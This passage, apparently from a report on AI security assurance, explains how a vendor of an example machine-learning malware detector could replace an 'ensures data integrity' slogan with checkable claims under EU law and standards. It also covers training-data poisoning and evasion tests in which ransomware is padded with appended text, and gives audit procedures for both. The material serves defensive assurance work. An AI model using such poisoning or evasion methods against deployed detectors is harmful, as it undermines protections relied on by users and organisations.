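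The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, matters more to the example detector because it covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Annex I requires a product to protect data, commands, programs and settings against any change the user has not authorised, and to report corruption. This requirement applies where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows it is relevant.

This duty covers integrity in the narrow sense. If an intruder edits the installed weights or the alert threshold, the detector should prevent or report the change. A poisoned training file makes no unauthorized change on the customer's computer, so it falls outside this duty. The Act also requires security appropriate to a product's risks, and a regulator could argue that this includes protection against poisoning.

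The Act puts many security products in stricter classes:

| Class | Examples | Assessment before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Antivirus software, password managers, systems that collect and analyse security logs | The manufacturer may assess the product itself if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body must |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | An outside body, or a European cybersecurity certificate |

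The example detector belongs in class I. A similar model that inspected network traffic for intruders would belong in class II, even though the risk of poisoning might be the same.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider still has to meet the parts on accuracy and robustness.

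The next table compares the texts as they stood in late 2026.

| Text | Meaning of integrity | Main evidence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Trust based on origin and rules; no unexpected change in transit | Hashes, signatures, supplier certificates | No |
| EN 304 223 | Undefined | Published hashes, source records, security tests | Only through a contract |
| NIST profile and overlays | Altered software, malware, inputs and data quality under one heading | Not settled | No; contracts may later require them |
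| AI Act | Does not rely on the word; covers accuracy, poisoning and evasion | Declared accuracy, technical documentation | Yes for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No change without the user's permission | Risk assessment, technical documentation, sometimes outside assessment | Yes, with most duties from December 2027 |

### What a checkable claim has to name

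A vendor could satisfy several of these texts and still tell customers only that its "AI ensures data integrity". Nobody can check that sentence, because it leaves out six things:

- **The object.** "Release 2026-40" identifies something an auditor can examine, and "our AI" does not.
- **The property.** The files may be unchanged, the labels may be correct, or the verdicts may be accurate. Each needs a different test.
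- **The attacker's assumed powers.** These include what the attacker can see, submit or alter, and how much of it.
- **The method.** This is what the vendor does to obtain the property, such as signing the files or checking a sample of labels.
- **The evidence.** Somebody outside the company must be able to examine it or repeat the test.
- **The exclusions.** A reader should not have to work out what the vendor has left unsaid.

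Leaving out the attacker causes the most confusion. "Our model resists poisoning" could be true for ten bad files and false for ten thousand.

### Four claims for the example detector

The vendor could replace its slogan with the four claims below. The detection figures in the third claim come from EMBER2024, and all the other numbers are invented.

**Its files**

> Release 2026-40 consists of the weights, the feature program and the settings file. The detector will not load them if any file differs from our signed manifest, if the signature is missing, or if the release is older than the one installed. This holds against an attacker who controls the download server, but not against one who can use our signing account or has administrator rights on the customer's computer. Customers can get the manifest, the public log entry and our test results. We make no claim here about changes before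 signing or about how well the detector works.

An auditor would test the detector by changing one byte in each file, deleting the signature and supplying last year's release. The detector should reject the files every time. The auditor would also compare the public log with the vendor's release schedule and ask who can use the signing account. A new customer has no installed release to compare with, so the auditor would need to know how the installer determines which version is current.

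**Its training data**

> The training set for release 2026-40 contains 1,000,000 files. We compared every file and label with the hashes we signed at collection and found no changes except those recorded in our correction log. Analysts who could not see the labels examined a random sample of 1,000 files and disagreed with 20 of the labels. We assume that an intruder can edit the stored data but cannot forge our signatures or alter the log, and that strangers can submit any file. Auditors may inspect the hashes, the log and the sample. We do not claim that the set is free of poisoned files.

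An auditor would recompute the hashes, check the differences against the log, and have other analysts label a fresh sample. For 20 errors in 1,000 labels, the usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%, or between 12,000 and 31,000 wrong labels in the whole set. This interval assumes that the analysts were right.

**Its predictions**

> We trained a detector on files up to week 28, using the same procedure as for release 2026-40, and tested it on files that first appeared in weeks 29 to 40. With false alarms held to 1%, it detected 94.5% of 303,000 malicious files. The test covers the evasion methods that criminals used in those files. We assumed that nobody had poisoned the training data or corrupted the test labels. Auditors may rerun the test. We do not claim the same results for a customer's own software or for malware that antivirus products have not yet recognised.

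The claim describes an older detector because nobody can test this week's release on the next 12 weeks of files. An auditor would therefore check that the training procedure had not changed, and that no test file or later information had entered the training set. The auditor would then compare the scores with the labels to confirm the figures.

With so many files, chance matters little. If the files were independent, the margin of error would be

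1.96 × √(0.945 × 0.055 / 303,000) ≈ 0.08 percentage points

The larger uncertainty is whether the test files resemble those on the customer's computers, which this formula can't measure.

If the vendor used 1,000 models that vote, it could add a certified claim, such as "80% of test files received a correct verdict that adding or removing any 119 training files could not change". An auditor would check how the vendor assigned files to groups, retrain some of the models and recount the votes.

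**Its run-time inputs**

> We chose 1,000 working ransomware files at random from those that release 2026-40 detects. Our testers could add up to 1 MB of text to the end of each file and try 100 versions, seeing the score each time. The detector caught every version of 870 files. Auditors may examine the test files and repeat the attack. We make no claim about other alterations, such as rewriting or compressing the program, or about attackers who can make more attempts.

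An auditor would repeat the attack on some of the files and confirm that the altered ransomware still ran, because more than a third of the altered malware in Severi and colleagues' tests stopped working. The auditor should also try a better attack within the same limits. If the vendor's testers chose their text badly, the figure of 870 may reflect that choice more than the detector's performance.

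Even a perfect result would prove less than a certificate does. If none of 300 randomly chosen files had evaded the detector, the testers could be 95% confident that this attack works on no more than about 1% of such files (3/300), but another attack could still work on all of them.

### Whether buyers can use such claims

Precise claims are useful because they can be proved false. If a vendor claims that its detector loads only signed files and it loads an unsigned one, the claim is wrong, and the customer can demand a repair or perhaps a refund. A vendor that claims only to "ensure data integrity" can reply that it meant something else. A vendor may also discover gaps in its own checks when it writes precise claims. For example, a company that has never checked a random sample of its labels will find that it has no figure to report.

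The objection to such precise claims is that most buyers cannot use them. A hospital's IT manager may not know whether catching 870 files out of 1,000 is good, or whether real criminals would stop at 1 MB of text. The vendor also chooses which attacker to test against, and will naturally prefer one it can defeat. If a competitor tests a different alteration, the buyer cannot compare the two products. Long exclusions may do more to shield the vendor from customers' complaints than to protect customers from attackers.

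Much of this is right, but it applies even more strongly to the slogan, which nobody can use. A hospital does not have to check the claims itself. An insurer, a government purchasing office or an assessment body could check them for many buyers, and one competent reader who finds a false claim can warn the rest. The joint guidance also calls for customers to review suppliers' security claims before they accept a model, which they can do only if the claims are specific enough.

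Buyers can compare vendors' claims only if the vendors test against the same attacker, which outside review alone does not ensure. Neither EN 304 223 nor the two EU laws specify how many poisoned files a malware detector must withstand or which altered files it must still catch. Until a standards body sets these requirements, a buyer can at least ask competing vendors to run the same test.

Vendors can also put a short summary before the full claims. For the example detector, it might read: "We check that the installed files are the ones we released. We cannot rule out that someone has poisoned the training data. In our latest test, the detector missed about one malicious file in 18, and it will miss a larger share of files that attackers have altered to evade detection."
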